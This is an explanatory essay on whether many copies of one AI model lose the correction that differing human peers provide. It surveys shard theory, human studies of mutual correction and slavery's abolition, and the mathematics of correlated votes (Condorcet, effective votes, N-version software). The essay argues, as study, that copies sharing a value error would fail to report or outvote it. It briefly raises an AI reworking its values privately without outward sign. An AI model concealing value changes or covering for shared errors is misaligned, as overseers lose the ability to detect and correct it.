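# Copies of one AI model and the loss of correction by differing peers

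## Human upbringing as evidence about AI values

AI developers usually train a model once and then run many copies of it. The copies serve different users and do different jobs, but they all have the same learned values, so a fault in one copy's values is likely to be in every copy. People, by contrast, grow up in different homes, with different teachers and friends, and partly for that reason they object to different things in one another's conduct. Their objections give a society a check on bad values that a population of copies may lack, however large it is.

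Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to give AI systems the aims and values their makers intend, see human upbringing as a reason for hope. They argue that children learn their values, that most grow into reasonably decent adults, and that AI systems learn in a roughly similar way. But if part of adult decency depends on living among people who think differently, the comparison is less encouraging for copies of one model than it looks.

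### Weights, training and copies

The models behind today's chatbots are programs called neural networks. Training sets a model's *weights*, the huge collection of numbers that determines how it responds to input.

A language model's training has two main parts. In the first, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text in an enormous body of human writing, and an algorithm adjusts the weights after each batch to make the predictions a little better. Researchers call this self-supervised learning because the text itself supplies the right answers. The second part is reinforcement learning, or training by reward. The model produces answers, people or another program score them, and the algorithm changes the weights to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

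After training, the developer deploys the model. A *copy* of the model (or an instance) is one running session. Thousands of people may each be talking to a copy at the same moment, and a company may set hundreds of copies to work on one project. All the copies have identical weights, but they receive different text, such as the conversation so far or the user's instructions, and chance plays some part in the words they produce.

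A *value error* is a stable tendency to weigh something in a way that conflicts with a stated standard. The standard must be stated because people disagree about values. For example, putting politeness above candour can be an error under one company's guidelines but not under another's. The argument from upbringing uses a modest standard, roughly the decency most people expect of a neighbour or colleague, which includes not cheating and having some regard for those who cannot retaliate.

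### Shard theory and the inference from human beings

The most developed form of the argument from upbringing is shard theory, which Pope, Turner and colleagues set out in the essay series *Shard Theory* (2022). A *shard* is a learned influence on decisions that is active in the kinds of situation that once reinforced it. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, uses the example of a friend's smile. Someone tells a joke, the friend smiles, and the smile activates the teller's reward circuitry. The brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the reward, such as the decision to tell the joke or to see the friend at all. After enough of these episodes, the person has a lasting inclination to seek the friend's company.

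Quintin Pope, one of the theory's two main proponents, explained it in 2023 on AXRP, a podcast about AI alignment research. He compared a person's values to a negotiated coalition of such influences rather than a single final goal. On his account, the genome specifies very little of this directly. It produces a brain that learns to predict its surroundings and has some fairly simple reward circuits, such as one for sugar, and the person's values are then learned. Pope does not think people start as blank slates. His starting guess for any behavioural trait is that genes and environment matter about equally, but he thinks genes act mostly by shaping what a person finds rewarding.

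The inference to AI has four steps:

1. People acquire most of their values within a lifetime, by learning to predict the world and by learning from reward.
2. Most people turn out tolerably decent.
3. Developers train AI models by a broadly similar process.
4. So models trained in this way may acquire acceptable values too.

Pope supported the similarity in step 3 by noting that engineers who sought only good performance ended up training models mostly on prediction, with a little reward learning added. He thinks the brain learns the same way. The resemblance is broad, and he acknowledged differences, such as that a brain's reward circuits operate from birth, whereas developers at the time mostly added reward at the end of training.

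In one small experiment, a network learned to run mazes. During training, the agent started at the bottom left and the cheese was towards the upper right, while the walls varied. When the experimenters moved the cheese, the agent still went to the upper right. Alex Turner, the other main proponent of shard theory, later examined the network with his group. According to Pope, they found two separate influences, one that drew the agent to any nearby cheese and another that otherwise drew it to the upper right of the region it was in. This is fairly good evidence that reward can leave a network with several situational inclinations instead of one overall goal, but it is hardly evidence that those inclinations will together make the network behave decently.

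Pope's main reason for studying human values is that he thinks they are full of features nobody knows to ask for. In his view, the best chance of getting those features into an AI is to repeat, as far as possible, the process that produced them in people. This argument does not depend on the maze or any other single experiment. He illustrated it on the podcast AXRP by asking listeners to imagine reproducing a classical painting. A photograph captures the colours more exactly than any copyist could, but a copyist with a brush will partly reproduce things the photograph misses entirely, such as the texture of the paint, even if nobody thought to ask for them. Daniel Filan, the host, objected that a camera gives much finer control over whatever one can measure. Pope agreed that the analogy fails there, because no working method exists for engineering values directly.

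Pope (2023) made the same point more bluntly in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, a written reply to a researcher who considers it nearly certain that AI will end humanity. He wrote that human upbringing is "the one value formation process we know is compatible with our own values", and that it would be a terrible idea to aim for something else.

This establishes less than step 4 might suggest on a quick reading. When Filan asked what shard theory itself contributed to his optimism, Pope answered that it shows that prediction plus reward is the sort of process that can produce real values, so the project is not doomed from the start. He added that it cannot show that the values will be good, because "some humans are evil". The rest of his optimism came from other sources, such as the consistent behavior of trained networks and how much better GPT-4 handled his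 ethical puzzles than earlier models had.

### The objection from shared errors

Even if all four steps are sound, they concern how one learner comes by its values. Decent adults are also members of a society, and the other members keep working on them. This gives rise to an objection:

1. Part of human decency comes from lifelong correction by other people.
2. That correction works partly because the other people do not share the errors they correct.
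3. Copies of one model do share one another's errors.
4. So the human case overstates how reliable a population of copies will be.

Premise 1 is empirical. Pope would probably accept some version of it, since he told Filan that people give each other feedback on which preferences to have, and that this feedback shapes what each person regards as acceptable in their own mind. He named social endorsement as one of the two biggest factors that separate what we call values from our other planning habits, the other being endorsement on reflection. The size of the effect is still an open question. The objection is minor if reward circuits and a few years of childhood account for nearly all of a person's values, because adults would then stay decent without much help, but it is serious if adults tend to drift when nobody around them objects. Research on how people correct one another can help estimate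 the effect, though it was not designed with AI in mind.

Premise 2 is mainly conceptual. To object to a judgement on its merits, someone has to judge differently. An official who sees nothing wrong with small bribes will not complain when a colleague takes one, and neither will other officials who share his opinion. But people often correct faults they have themselves. An official who takes bribes and is ashamed of it can still warn a new recruit, because he shares the recruit's temptation but his view of bribery is sound. So the premise applies in full only where the would-be critics share the error in their judgement as well as in their conduct. The premise also needs the word "partly", because some correction requires no difference in values. A friend who reminds you of a promise you forgot may care about promises as much as you do.

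Premise 3 is partly true by definition and partly empirical. Copies have the same weights by definition. Pope's *My Objections* divides any learning system into three levels. The top level is the instructions that configure learning, which are the genome in people and the training code in AI. The middle level is what the system has learned, stored in the brain's connections or the model's weights. The bottom level is the momentary activity that applies this learning to the current situation. Two people have similar genomes but differ in what they have learned, because each generation has to learn its skills and values afresh from its own surroundings. This is true even of identical twins. Two copies of a model have both the same training code and the same learned weights, and differ only in their momentary activity.

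Whether an error in the store appears in every copy on every occasion is an empirical question. Pope himself stressed how much a language model's apparent values depend on its prompt, the text it has received. A copy told to act as a harsh critic might flag something that a copy told to be helpful does not. This seems to be the best reason to doubt premise 3, but its strength depends on whether the prompt changes what the model treats as wrong or only how readily it criticizes.

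Suppose, with an invented figure, that a given kind of upbringing leaves one learner in ten with a particular value error. In a human society, the other nine can object to it. If developers train one model by an equally good process and then copy it, there is a nine-in-ten chance that no copy has the error and a one-in-ten chance that every copy has it and none objects. The average rate of error is the same in both cases, and the comparison does not imply that copies will behave badly, or even worse than people. But observers have only ever seen mixed human societies, in which the sound majority restrains the rest, so they should not credit all of the resulting good behaviour to the upbringing of individuals.

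Defenders of the human analogy can fairly reply that a model also learns from people who differ from one another, through the writing of millions and the scores of many human raters. Its weights might therefore already reflect much of what differing peers contribute. But raters can only penalise what they see during training. If an error first matters later, perhaps in work that copies do mostly among themselves, raters discover it late or not at all. Other differences between people and models favour the models. Developers can test a model in far more situations than any employer could test an applicant, and the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger has argued that similarity among AI systems has safety advantages.

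Pope's painting is also relevant here, because repeating a process preserves its unnoticed benefits only if the repetition includes the parts that caused them. Arguments with people who grew up differently may be one of those parts. On AXRP, Filan asked Pope why shard theorists were not trying to recreate something like a human childhood for AI. Pope answered that current training already closely resembles the brain, and that the remaining ways of making it more brain-like seemed to him either unimportant or harmful. He may be right about learning within a single mind, but his answer doesn't address how minds influence each other, which is what the objection is about.

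Nate Soares, another alignment researcher, doubts that a model would turn out decent in the first place. He thinks kindness took its human form because of the particular conditions in which it helped our ancestors win allies and trust, and because of how human brains happen to work. Other traits, such as a reputation for honesty, could have served the same purpose, so he expects a differently built mind under similar pressures to end up with something other than kindness. The objection from shared errors, by contrast, applies even to a model that turns out about as decent as a typical person.

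### Correcting a decision and correcting a member

Other people's objections can *correct a decision* or *correct a member* of the group. Suppose one of three cooks in a restaurant kitchen wants to serve yesterday's fish, and the other two refuse and throw it away. They have corrected a decision, but the cook's values haven't changed, and he may well serve old fish the next evening he works alone. If months beside colleagues who worry about customers' health gradually make him worry about it too, they have corrected a member, and he throws old fish away even when nobody is watching.

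Lifelong correction among people includes a good deal of the second kind, but it is mostly unavailable to deployed copies. A person or another copy can persuade a copy to change its answer, and the copy may keep the new view for the rest of the session. Its weights don't change, however, so the next session starts with the old tendency. Some products save notes between sessions, which can preserve a lesson, but only as an extra instruction to an unchanged model.

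A developer has to retrain a model to correct it. Retraining has one great advantage, since the new weights can replace the old ones in every copy at once, while a society has to persuade its members one by one. But the developer must first find the error, and copies that share it are poor at reporting it.

Pope considers fixed weights an advantage of current AI. He observed that a human brain can rework its whole moral outlook through private reflection without giving any outward sign, which he would consider a bad property in an AI. He thought it very good that GPT-4's weights change only when its developers deliberately train it on inputs and outputs they can inspect. The speaker in the talk *What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?*, however, notes that people's values keep developing as they meet new situations, and does not want AI to cut off that moral learning. A developer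 could partly address both concerns by keeping the weights fixed during use and retraining often on what users and critics report. Correcting the model would then depend on how many people with differing views examine its work and whether the developer acts on what they find.

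## How people who differ correct each other's values

The objection from shared errors assumes that other people help to keep adults decent, and that they manage it partly because they are different. It helps to follow one correction from start to finish. Suppose a man pays his cleaner late whenever it suits him and sees nothing wrong with it. For other people to correct him, four things have to happen:

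1. Some people judge the matter differently, because their genes, upbringing or position in society differ from his.
2. His error shows, either in what he does or in how he defends it.
3. Someone who lacks the error objects. She argues with him, shames him or makes him pay for it.
4. He changes his mind, or the group overrules him and the cleaner gets her money on time while he grumbles.

A group that overrules a member corrects its decision, but it corrects the member only if he changes his mind. Behaviour geneticists, psychologists, economists and historians have each studied a different part of this process.

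### Where the differences come from

Twin studies are the usual way to estimate how much genes and upbringing account for differences between people. Identical twins share practically all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average about half of the genes that vary from person to person, and both kinds usually grow up in one home. If identical twins agree about the death penalty more often than fraternal twins do, researchers attribute the extra agreement to genes. The simplest method doubles the gap between the correlations for identical and fraternal twins to estimate the share of variation associated with genetic differences. Any remaining differences between identical twins must come from things they do not share, such as friends or jobs, or from measurement error.

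John Alford, Carolyn Funk and John Hibbing applied this method to political attitudes in *Are Political Orientations Genetically Transmitted?* (2005). They analyzed several thousand American twins' answers to 28 short items on subjects such as school prayer and the death penalty. On the average item, genetic differences accounted for about a third of the variation, the shared home for about a sixth, and everything else for about half, so even people with the same genes and parents disagree a good deal.

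Critics of twin studies doubt that families and teachers treat fraternal twins as similarly as identical twins. If they don't, the estimate for genes is too high. The last figure is more reliable because it depends only on how much identical twins differ from each other. But it also includes differences caused by careless answers, so real disagreement must account for somewhat less than half.

These studies support the claim that people's values vary for several reasons at once, but they don't show whose values are right. They also account only for differences within the sample, so they can't reveal an error that everyone in it shares. If everyone in a society approved of slavery, a twin study of attitudes to slavery there would have no variation to explain.

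### Why it helps to argue with someone else

The clearest evidence that people catch one another's mistakes when they argue concerns logic rather than values. In the Wason selection task, a standard puzzle in the psychology of reasoning, participants see four cards showing, for example, A, K, 4 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants must choose which cards to turn over to check the rule that a vowel always has an even number on its back. Most pick the A alone, or the A and the 4. The right answer is the A and the 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule.

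David Moshman and Molly Geil gave the puzzle to 143 American undergraduates in 1998. Nine per cent of those who worked alone solved it. Others worked in groups of five or six and had to agree on an answer. Seventy per cent of the groups that discussed the puzzle from the start got it right, as did 80 per cent of the groups whose members had first tried it alone. The gap between individuals and groups is very large, though the group percentages are imprecise because there were only 20 groups.

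Part of the gap arises because a group of six has six chances of including someone who sees the answer and can explain it to the rest. But if each member had an independent 9 per cent chance of seeing it, only about 43 per cent of groups of six would include such a person, and about 38 per cent of groups of five. The groups did much better than that, so discussion probably produced right answers that no member had before it began. Sperber and Mercier also observe, in *Reasoning as a Social Competence* (2012), that groups sometimes reason better than any of their members.

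According to Big Think, Hugo Mercier believes human reasoning evolved for arguing with others. In the theory he developed with Dan Sperber, people are lazy and one-sided when they produce reasons for their own views, but fairly demanding when they judge other people's reasons. A person thinking alone therefore stops at the first argument that sounds good enough, while a person in a group has to convince someone else.

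In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016), Emmanuel Trouche, Mercier and two colleagues tested whether people judge an argument more critically when they think it is someone else's. Participants solved some reasoning problems and wrote down an argument for each answer. Later they judged other people's arguments on the same problems, but the experimenters included one of the participant's own and presented it as a stranger's. Among those who did not notice, more than half rejected the argument they had written a few minutes earlier, and they were more likely to reject it when it was wrong. This complicates the simple view that correction depends on diversity, because the critic and the author were the same person, and criticism still worked when the critic thought the argument was someone else's.

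This may carry over only partly to values. The selection task has a solution that almost everyone accepts once they see it. Some value errors are similar, because they rest on a bad inference or a false factual belief that a good listener can expose. Others rest on a starting point that the listener may share, in which case she may find nothing in the argument to reject.

Shared inclinations can hinder correction even in logic. Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso, in *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning*, asked 239 Argentinian undergraduates to judge whether short arguments were valid, either alone or in groups. People tend to accept a bad argument if they like its conclusion, and the researchers expected discussion to weaken this tendency. The groups did better overall, but not significantly better on the invalid arguments. Moshman himself later stressed that groups can also be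 less rational than their members, and that much depends on their size, circumstances and whether the members respect one another's reasons.

### Fines for free riders in 16 cities

People also correct one another by punishing bad conduct. The largest comparison of how this works in different societies is *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008), in which 1,120 university students in 16 cities, from Boston to Chengdu, took part in the same experiment.

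Four anonymous students each received 20 tokens, worth real money, and decided how many to put into a common project. Each token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four, regardless of who had contributed it. If all four gave everything, each would end up with 32 tokens instead of 20. But each player always earned more by keeping their own tokens, since a contributed token returned only 0.4 to the person who gave it. After each round, the players saw what the others had given. Only one version of the game then let them spend tokens to fine each other, with each token spent taking three from the person fined. The same four people played ten rounds with fines and ten without.

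Without fines, contributions dwindled almost everywhere. Being able to fine raised contributions in 11 of the 16 cities, though the statistical evidence was weak in some of them. It made no significant difference in the other five. Average contributions with fines ranged from 5.7 tokens in Athens to 18 in Boston.

The researchers traced much of this spread to whom people fined. In every city, some players fined others who had contributed at least as much as they had, which the researchers call *antisocial punishment*. It was rare in some places, but in others people fined generous players as harshly as free riders. The more antisocial punishment there was in a city, the less people contributed (rank correlation −0.90). Revenge is a likely motive in most of the cities, because players who had just been fined became more likely to punish antisocially. They could only guess whom to fine in return,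 since nobody learned who had fined them. In *Revisiting the Antisocial Punishment Across Societies Experiment*, Lucas and Malki (2018) offer another interpretation of the data that takes this anonymity into account. Herrmann and colleagues also suggest that some players may have resented generous players for making them look bad, or wanted to push decent contributors to give even more.

The free riders' response to fines is the useful result for the four-step account. In all but one city, fined players who had given less than the group average gave more in the next round, although the increase was statistically significant in only 11 cities. Objection can therefore change conduct, but this result doesn't show whether it changed anyone's values, because a player who has come to care about the group makes the same contribution as one who only wants to avoid another fine.

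The experiment also doesn't support the idea that people correct one another better the more they differ. In countries whose citizens more firmly condemned tax evasion and fare dodging, students fined free riders more and generous players less. Students in countries with a stronger rule of law also fined generous players less. These are correlations across 16 groups of students, and the countries differ in many other ways. But they are consistent with the view that fines improve conduct when most of the people imposing them agree on a sound norm, and push people away from the norm when enough players resent it.

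### Who objected to slavery

In these experiments, the people who lose out can object at once. Errors are harder to correct when they benefit the people who hold them and harm others who have little say. Elizabeth Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, studies the abolition of slavery as such a case.

According to the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, Anderson opened a lecture on the subject with John Newton, a deeply religious man who traded in slaves without moral scruple. He came to look back on this with horror only later in life, after abolitionists had begun to seriously challenge the trade. Newton's demanding moral code and ample time to reflect seem not to have been enough until other people objected.

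Anderson thinks this is typical. In *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), a podcast from the Prindle Institute, she argues that power biases moral judgement. Powerful people can impose rules on others who have no real choice but to comply, and then mistake that compliance for consent. In one of her mostly American examples, slaveholders wrote volumes arguing that the people they owned lived more contentedly than wage workers in the North. Further argument among comfortable people did little to settle the matter. But enslaved people kept escaping north, while free workers did not move south in numbers to be enslaved, which counted against the claim. Anderson treats each escape, broken tool and unauthorized absence as evidence that enslaved people did not accept the rules imposed on them.

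The case of the French philosopher Nicolas de Condorcet suggests how far a sympathetic outsider might get without such people. He opposed slavery but wanted to phase it out so slowly that most people then born into it would have remained slaves for decades. He feared that immediate freedom would wreck the economy and ruin the owners. Yet he demanded equal rights for women at once, arguing that any delay would continue to violate those rights. Anderson reads the contrast as bias. One could reply that Condorcet sincerely expected the two reforms to have different economic effects. Even then, he gave the owners' losses heavy weight against the freedom of people who had no say in his reasoning.

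Anderson calls her remedy *contention*. People complain about a rule, demand its change and disrupt ordinary life until the powerful can no longer ignore them. The underlying principle, stated in *The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson, 2014), is that societies are more likely to correct systematic moral biases when everyone affected can help try out new arrangements and judge the results.

British abolition is a partial example of people who differ correcting each other's values. The historian Orville Vernon Burton notes that Quakers founded the first British abolitionist organization in 1783, and that a national committee followed in 1787. Committee members Thomas Clarkson and Granville Sharp investigated the slave trade and gave lectures, sometimes with Olaudah Equiano, a former slave whose autobiography they promoted. HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023) describes how local groups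 across the country sent Parliament large numbers of petitions, and how a boycott of slave-grown sugar drew in people of different classes and churches. Parliament abolished the trade in 1807 and slavery in 1833.

The people whom slavery harmed certainly supplied evidence against it. *Slavery and Emancipation*, in the Claremont Review of Books, argues that their steady resistance gave abolitionists around the Atlantic their best answer to the claim that slavery was benign. But Animal Charity Evaluators, which assesses animal-advocacy groups, reports a historical consensus that the threat of slave uprisings played no major role in the law of 1807. Opponents of abolition invoked that threat far more often than supporters did. A failed uprising in Demerara in the 1820s later made British opinion more favourable to emancipation, so Anderson's account seems to fit 1833 better than 1807. In the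 earlier campaign, most objectors in Britain had not suffered from the trade themselves, although some people who had, like Equiano, told them what it was like.

A harmful practice can be reformed without its victims leading the campaign. Many countries have laws to protect small children and animals, who can't organize petitions. But someone has to notice the harm and care about it, and people who profit from the practice are badly placed to do either.

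Anderson (2013), in *The Social Epistemology of Morality*, asks why the end of slavery counts as a correction and not merely as a change of opinion that we happen to like. She wants an answer that doesn't presuppose our present beliefs, so she looks at how people reached their conclusion. Doctors trust a trial more if neither they nor the patients know who received the real drug, because this removes a known source of bias. She thinks a moral view similarly deserves more confidence if it has survived the objections of people who must live under it. This doesn't prove the view true, but it gives people a reason to prefer it even if they didn't already agree with it.

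### Mill and Longino on differing critics

John Stuart Mill gave the general argument for this in *On Liberty* (1859). He thought that people can correct their mistakes through experience and discussion, and that experience alone is not enough because people need discussion to interpret it. He also thought that people must hear opposing arguments "from persons who actually believe them", and not only from their own teachers. A teacher who rejects a view will tend to present it as he sees it and leave out its best points.

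In a 2001 study, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared groups that contained a sincere dissenter with groups in which someone had agreed to play devil's advocate. The sincere dissenter prompted more and better ideas from the others. This suggests that someone who acts out a disagreement is an imperfect substitute for someone who really disagrees, though the study is limited evidence about moral errors in particular.

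Helen Longino, a philosopher of science, worked out a more exact version in *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990). Her premise is that data support a theory only with the help of background assumptions. One of her examples is the chipped stones that archaeologists find at early human sites. Researchers who assumed that men's hunting drove human evolution saw tools for killing and butchering animals, while those who started from women's gathering saw tools for digging up and preparing plants. Each group could check its own reasoning carefully and find no fault in it. When everyone in a field shares an assumption, nobody thinks to criticize it because they don't recognize it as an assumption.

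Longino treats objectivity as a property of a community and sets four conditions for it. There must be public places for criticism. Critics and those they criticize must share some standards. The community must change in response to criticism. Intellectual authority must be spread fairly equally, so that nobody wins an argument by rank. People arguing for diversity can easily overlook the need for shared standards. A critic who has nothing in common with her audience can say that she dislikes their view, but to persuade them she has to appeal to something they already accept.

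### When different people still fail to correct one another

Mill and Longino describe what criticism can do when people voice it, but people often keep it to themselves. In the 1950s Solomon Asch asked small groups of students to say aloud which of three lines matched a fourth in length. All but one of each group were his accomplices, and in 12 of the 18 rounds they all gave the same wrong answer. The real participants went along with them in about a third of those rounds, although people who judged the lines alone almost never made a mistake. About a quarter of the participants never gave in.

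When one of Asch's accomplices gave the right answer, conformity fell to about a quarter of its previous level. Asch also tried a dissenter who was even further from the truth than the majority, and participants' errors still fell, to 9 per cent of the answers. This dissenter offered no good information and only showed participants that it was possible to disagree.

Many participants told Asch afterwards that they had doubted the majority but did not want to stand out, and participants conformed much less when they could write their answers privately. This suggests that most of them still saw the lines correctly. So a group may include someone who could correct it but who stays quiet because she thinks she is alone. An outside observer would see a unanimous group and might easily infer that nobody in it disagreed.

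Discussion can also make a shared leaning stronger. For *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie assembled about sixty citizens in Colorado. People from liberal Boulder and people from conservative Colorado Springs met in separate small groups to discuss climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Afterwards the liberal groups had mostly become more liberal and the conservative groups more conservative, and the members of each group disagreed less with each other, even when they gave their views anonymously. Psychologists call this *group polarization*. One explanation is that people in a like-minded group hear mostly arguments for the side they already favour. Another is that each wants to look at least as committed as the rest. The people in each group differed in personality, job and family, but not enough on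 the questions they discussed to correct their shared leaning.

In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (2015), the philosopher Evan Williams argues that our society is probably guilty of some serious, large-scale wrong without knowing it. His first argument is that almost every past society did things that its members accepted and that we now find appalling, and we have little reason to think ourselves the exception. His second is that there are many separate ways to go wrong. We might be mistaken about whose interests count, what is good for them, or what we owe to people far away. To use invented figures, if a society faces ten such questions and has an independent 90 per cent chance of answering each correctly, its chance of answering all ten correctly is only about 35 per cent.

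Slavery lasted for thousands of years even though some people recognized that it was wrong and objected to it. The historian Christopher Leslie Brown argued on the 80,000 Hours podcast that people in many civilizations questioned slavery and that slaves themselves periodically attacked it, but that there was no lasting and successful moral campaign against it before the British one in the eighteenth century. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, he attributes the timing of that campaign largely to circumstances that the American Revolution and its aftermath created. If he is right, differences among people had long produced critics of slavery, but people in power listened to them only under unusual political conditions.

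This is a reason not to overstate the contrast between people and copies. Human societies do correct their values, but they can take centuries to do it, and Williams may well be right that they still have errors to correct.

### Where difference is needed and where an audience will do

People can notice each other's errors even when they don't differ. If a man has to explain why his cleaner must wait, a listener who would have given the same reasons can often still tell him that he has muddled the dates or contradicted himself. The participants who rejected their own arguments when these were presented as a stranger's needed only enough distance to judge them properly.

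This works as long as he is only misapplying a standard that they both accept. If he thinks that cleaners matter less, the objection has to come from someone who disagrees, so a society depends on people whose values were shaped differently. The cleaner herself is most likely to object, since she is the one harmed, but a stranger who once cleaned houses or someone whose parents taught her otherwise might also do so.

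Whether a person changes after others object depends largely on how many people object and what they can do to him. Variety among the objectors doesn't help much with this, and it can hinder them if it keeps them from agreeing on a norm. One ally may be enough to make a critic speak up, as in Asch's experiments, but changing a law took petitions from all over Britain.

The best critic of a person's values often shares most of that person's outlook but differs on the one point where the person is wrong. The Quakers who attacked the slave trade read the same Bible as the members of Parliament they petitioned. A committee drawn from ten countries will have no such critic for an error common to all ten, even though it may look far more diverse than the Quakers and Parliament did.

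## Why a vote cannot remove an error that all voters share

The simplest way to pool a group's judgement is to count votes. This is especially easy with copies of an AI model, since anyone who can run one copy can ask a hundred the same question and take the most common answer. Voting often makes a group more accurate than its members, because the others can outvote a member who makes a mistake they don't share. But when most members make the same mistake, they outvote the few who are right.

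### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785, Condorcet worked out why a jury can be more reliable than its individual jurors. His theorem assumes that a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and that every voter has the same chance of being right, which is above one half. It also assumes that the votes are independent, so learning that one voter is wrong doesn't change the others' chances of being right. Then a majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties), and its chance of being right approaches 100 per cent.

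Suppose each voter is right 70 per cent of the time. With three voters, all three are right in 34.3 per cent of cases and exactly two in another 44.1 per cent, so the majority is right 78.4 per cent of the time. With 11 voters the figure is about 92 per cent, and with 101 it is more than 99.99 per cent. In a group that large, the share of correct votes is nearly always close to 70 per cent and very rarely falls below half. Adding voters has the opposite effect when each is usually wrong. If each of the 101 voters is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 2 per cent of the time.

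Suppose 101 voters are each right 70 per cent of the time, but are always right or wrong together. The other 100 votes add no information to the first, so the majority is right 70 per cent of the time, the same as a single voter.

In most groups, voters share some errors but not all. In *Jury Theorems* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021), Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann warn that votes are not necessarily independent just because the voters never influenced one another. Jurors who vote in secret have still heard the same witnesses, learned many of the same concepts and may have sat in the same stuffy room. These shared influences tend to make them right or wrong together. Copies of a model share the same weights, which are a much stronger common cause, so they can make the same mistake without communicating.

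Holding the common causes fixed may make the votes independent, but Dietrich and Spiekermann show that it usually undermines the theorem's other premise, that each juror is more likely to be right than wrong. For example, votes may be independent among trials in which jurors hear exactly the same evidence. But some bodies of evidence are misleading, perhaps because a witness lies convincingly, and a juror who hears one will probably be wrong. A larger jury is then even more likely to convict the wrong person. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that jurors in nearly all courtrooms and members of many expert panels share the same evidence. Adding jurors can reduce mistakes in interpreting that evidence, but it can't improve the evidence itself.

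The theorem also assumes that the question has a correct answer, and people may doubt that questions of value have one. For a value error, the correct answer is the one the stated standard gives. Someone who rejects that standard will not care how well a vote matches it, but the arithmetic is the same.

### How many votes a correlated group is worth

The *correlation* between two voters' errors, written ρ, measures how much more often the voters err together than they would by chance, given their separate error rates. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the voters are always right or wrong together. With ρ, one can calculate how many independent voters would be as informative as a given correlated group.

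Score each vote 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let σ² be the variance of one score, a measure of how much it varies from question to question. The variance of the total of n scores has two parts. Each vote contributes σ², which gives nσ². Each vote also varies together with each of the n − 1 others, which adds n(n − 1)ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the group's average score:

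σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

For m independent voters the variance would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the *effective number of votes*:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Nine voters with a correlation of 0.4 therefore count as 9/4.2, or about 2.1. As n grows, n_eff approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it, so a group of any size with a correlation of 0.4 counts as at most 2.5 voters. A million voters with a correlation of 0.9 count as about 1.1. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) studied the same problem for numerical estimates with correlated errors and found that the upper limits "tend to be remarkably low".

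The formula comes from survey research, where Leslie Kish used it to account for people in the same sampled group giving similar answers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applies it to panels of AI models that grade other models' work. He notes that it assumes all pairs of voters are about equally correlated. As a check, he also divides n by the largest eigenvalue of the table of correlations. This eigenvalue is 1 if all the voters are independent and n if they all err together.

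An invented panel shows why the check is useful. Suppose five of nine votes come from copies that always agree, and the other four come from unrelated models. The average correlation between pairs is 0.28, so the formula gives 2.8 effective votes, while the eigenvalue method gives 1.8. But five votes make a majority, so the copies decide every question and the other four votes never change the result. Neither figure reflects this, because both measure how much information the votes contain, not how a majority rule uses it.

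Voters can still do better together than alone when their votes are correlated. *The Condorcet Jury Theorem, Free Speech and Correlated Votes* (Ladha, 1991) extends Condorcet's theorem to such votes and links the result to free speech, which can help by keeping the correlation low.

### The value of disagreement

Some judgements are amounts, such as how much compensation to offer a customer, and a group can average them instead of voting. For averages there is an exact relation between a group's accuracy and how much its members differ. Krogh and Vedelsby, in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived it for groups of neural networks, and the social scientist Scott Page later popularized it as the diversity prediction theorem:

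group's squared error = average individual squared error − diversity

The group's error is the distance between its average estimate and the truth. Diversity is the average squared distance between each member's estimate and the group's average.

A member's distance from the truth is her distance from the group's average plus that average's distance from the truth. Squaring this sum gives the square of each distance plus a cross term. The cross terms cancel when averaged over the members, because the members' distances above and below their average add up to zero. The average squared error of the members is therefore the group's squared error plus diversity, which is the members' average squared distance from the group's average.

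Suppose the right compensation under a company's guidelines is £100, and three people suggest £80, £110 and £140. Their squared errors are 400, 100 and 1,600, which average 700. Their average suggestion is £110, and their diversity, the average squared distance from that figure, is 600. The group's squared error is the difference between the two, 100. Now suppose three copies of a model that tends to be too generous suggest £128, £130 and £132. Their average squared error is about 903, but their diversity is less than 3, so the group's squared error is 900. Averaging has removed the small random differences between the copies but not the generosity they share. Krogh and Vedelsby note that a million identical networks contain no more information than one.

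A new member who disagrees with the group helps only if they add more diversity than error. A fourth person who suggested £300 would add a lot of diversity to the first group but even more individual error, and the average would rise to £157.50.

Diversity can be measured without knowing the right answer. Since a squared error cannot be negative, the average individual error must be at least as large as the diversity, so strong disagreement proves that some members are badly wrong. Krogh and Vedelsby point out that agreement does not prove members are right, because members who share an error agree as closely as members who are right. This matters particularly for values, where nobody has a complete list of right answers and an observer may have little besides agreement to judge by.

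### Programs that fail together

Engineers met this problem in the 1970s and 1980s, when they tried to make software reliable by writing it several times. In *N-version programming*, separate programmers write N programs to the same specification, and the computer uses the majority's output. Enthusiasts expected the programs to fail independently. If two programs each failed on one input in a thousand, both would fail together on only one in a million. Some suggested that elaborate development methods would become unnecessary and that one could order the programs by post from hobbyists.

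Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained why programs can fail together even if their authors never meet. Their model has these steps:

1. For each input x, let θ(x) be the proportion of all suitable programmers whose program would fail on it. A hard input has a high θ.
2. Let p be the average of θ over all inputs. This is the failure rate of a randomly chosen program.
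3. Choose two programmers at random. On a particular input, both their programs fail with probability θ(x)².
4. Over all inputs, both programs fail with a probability equal to the average of θ². A variance is the average of the squares minus the square of the average, so this probability is p² + Var(θ).

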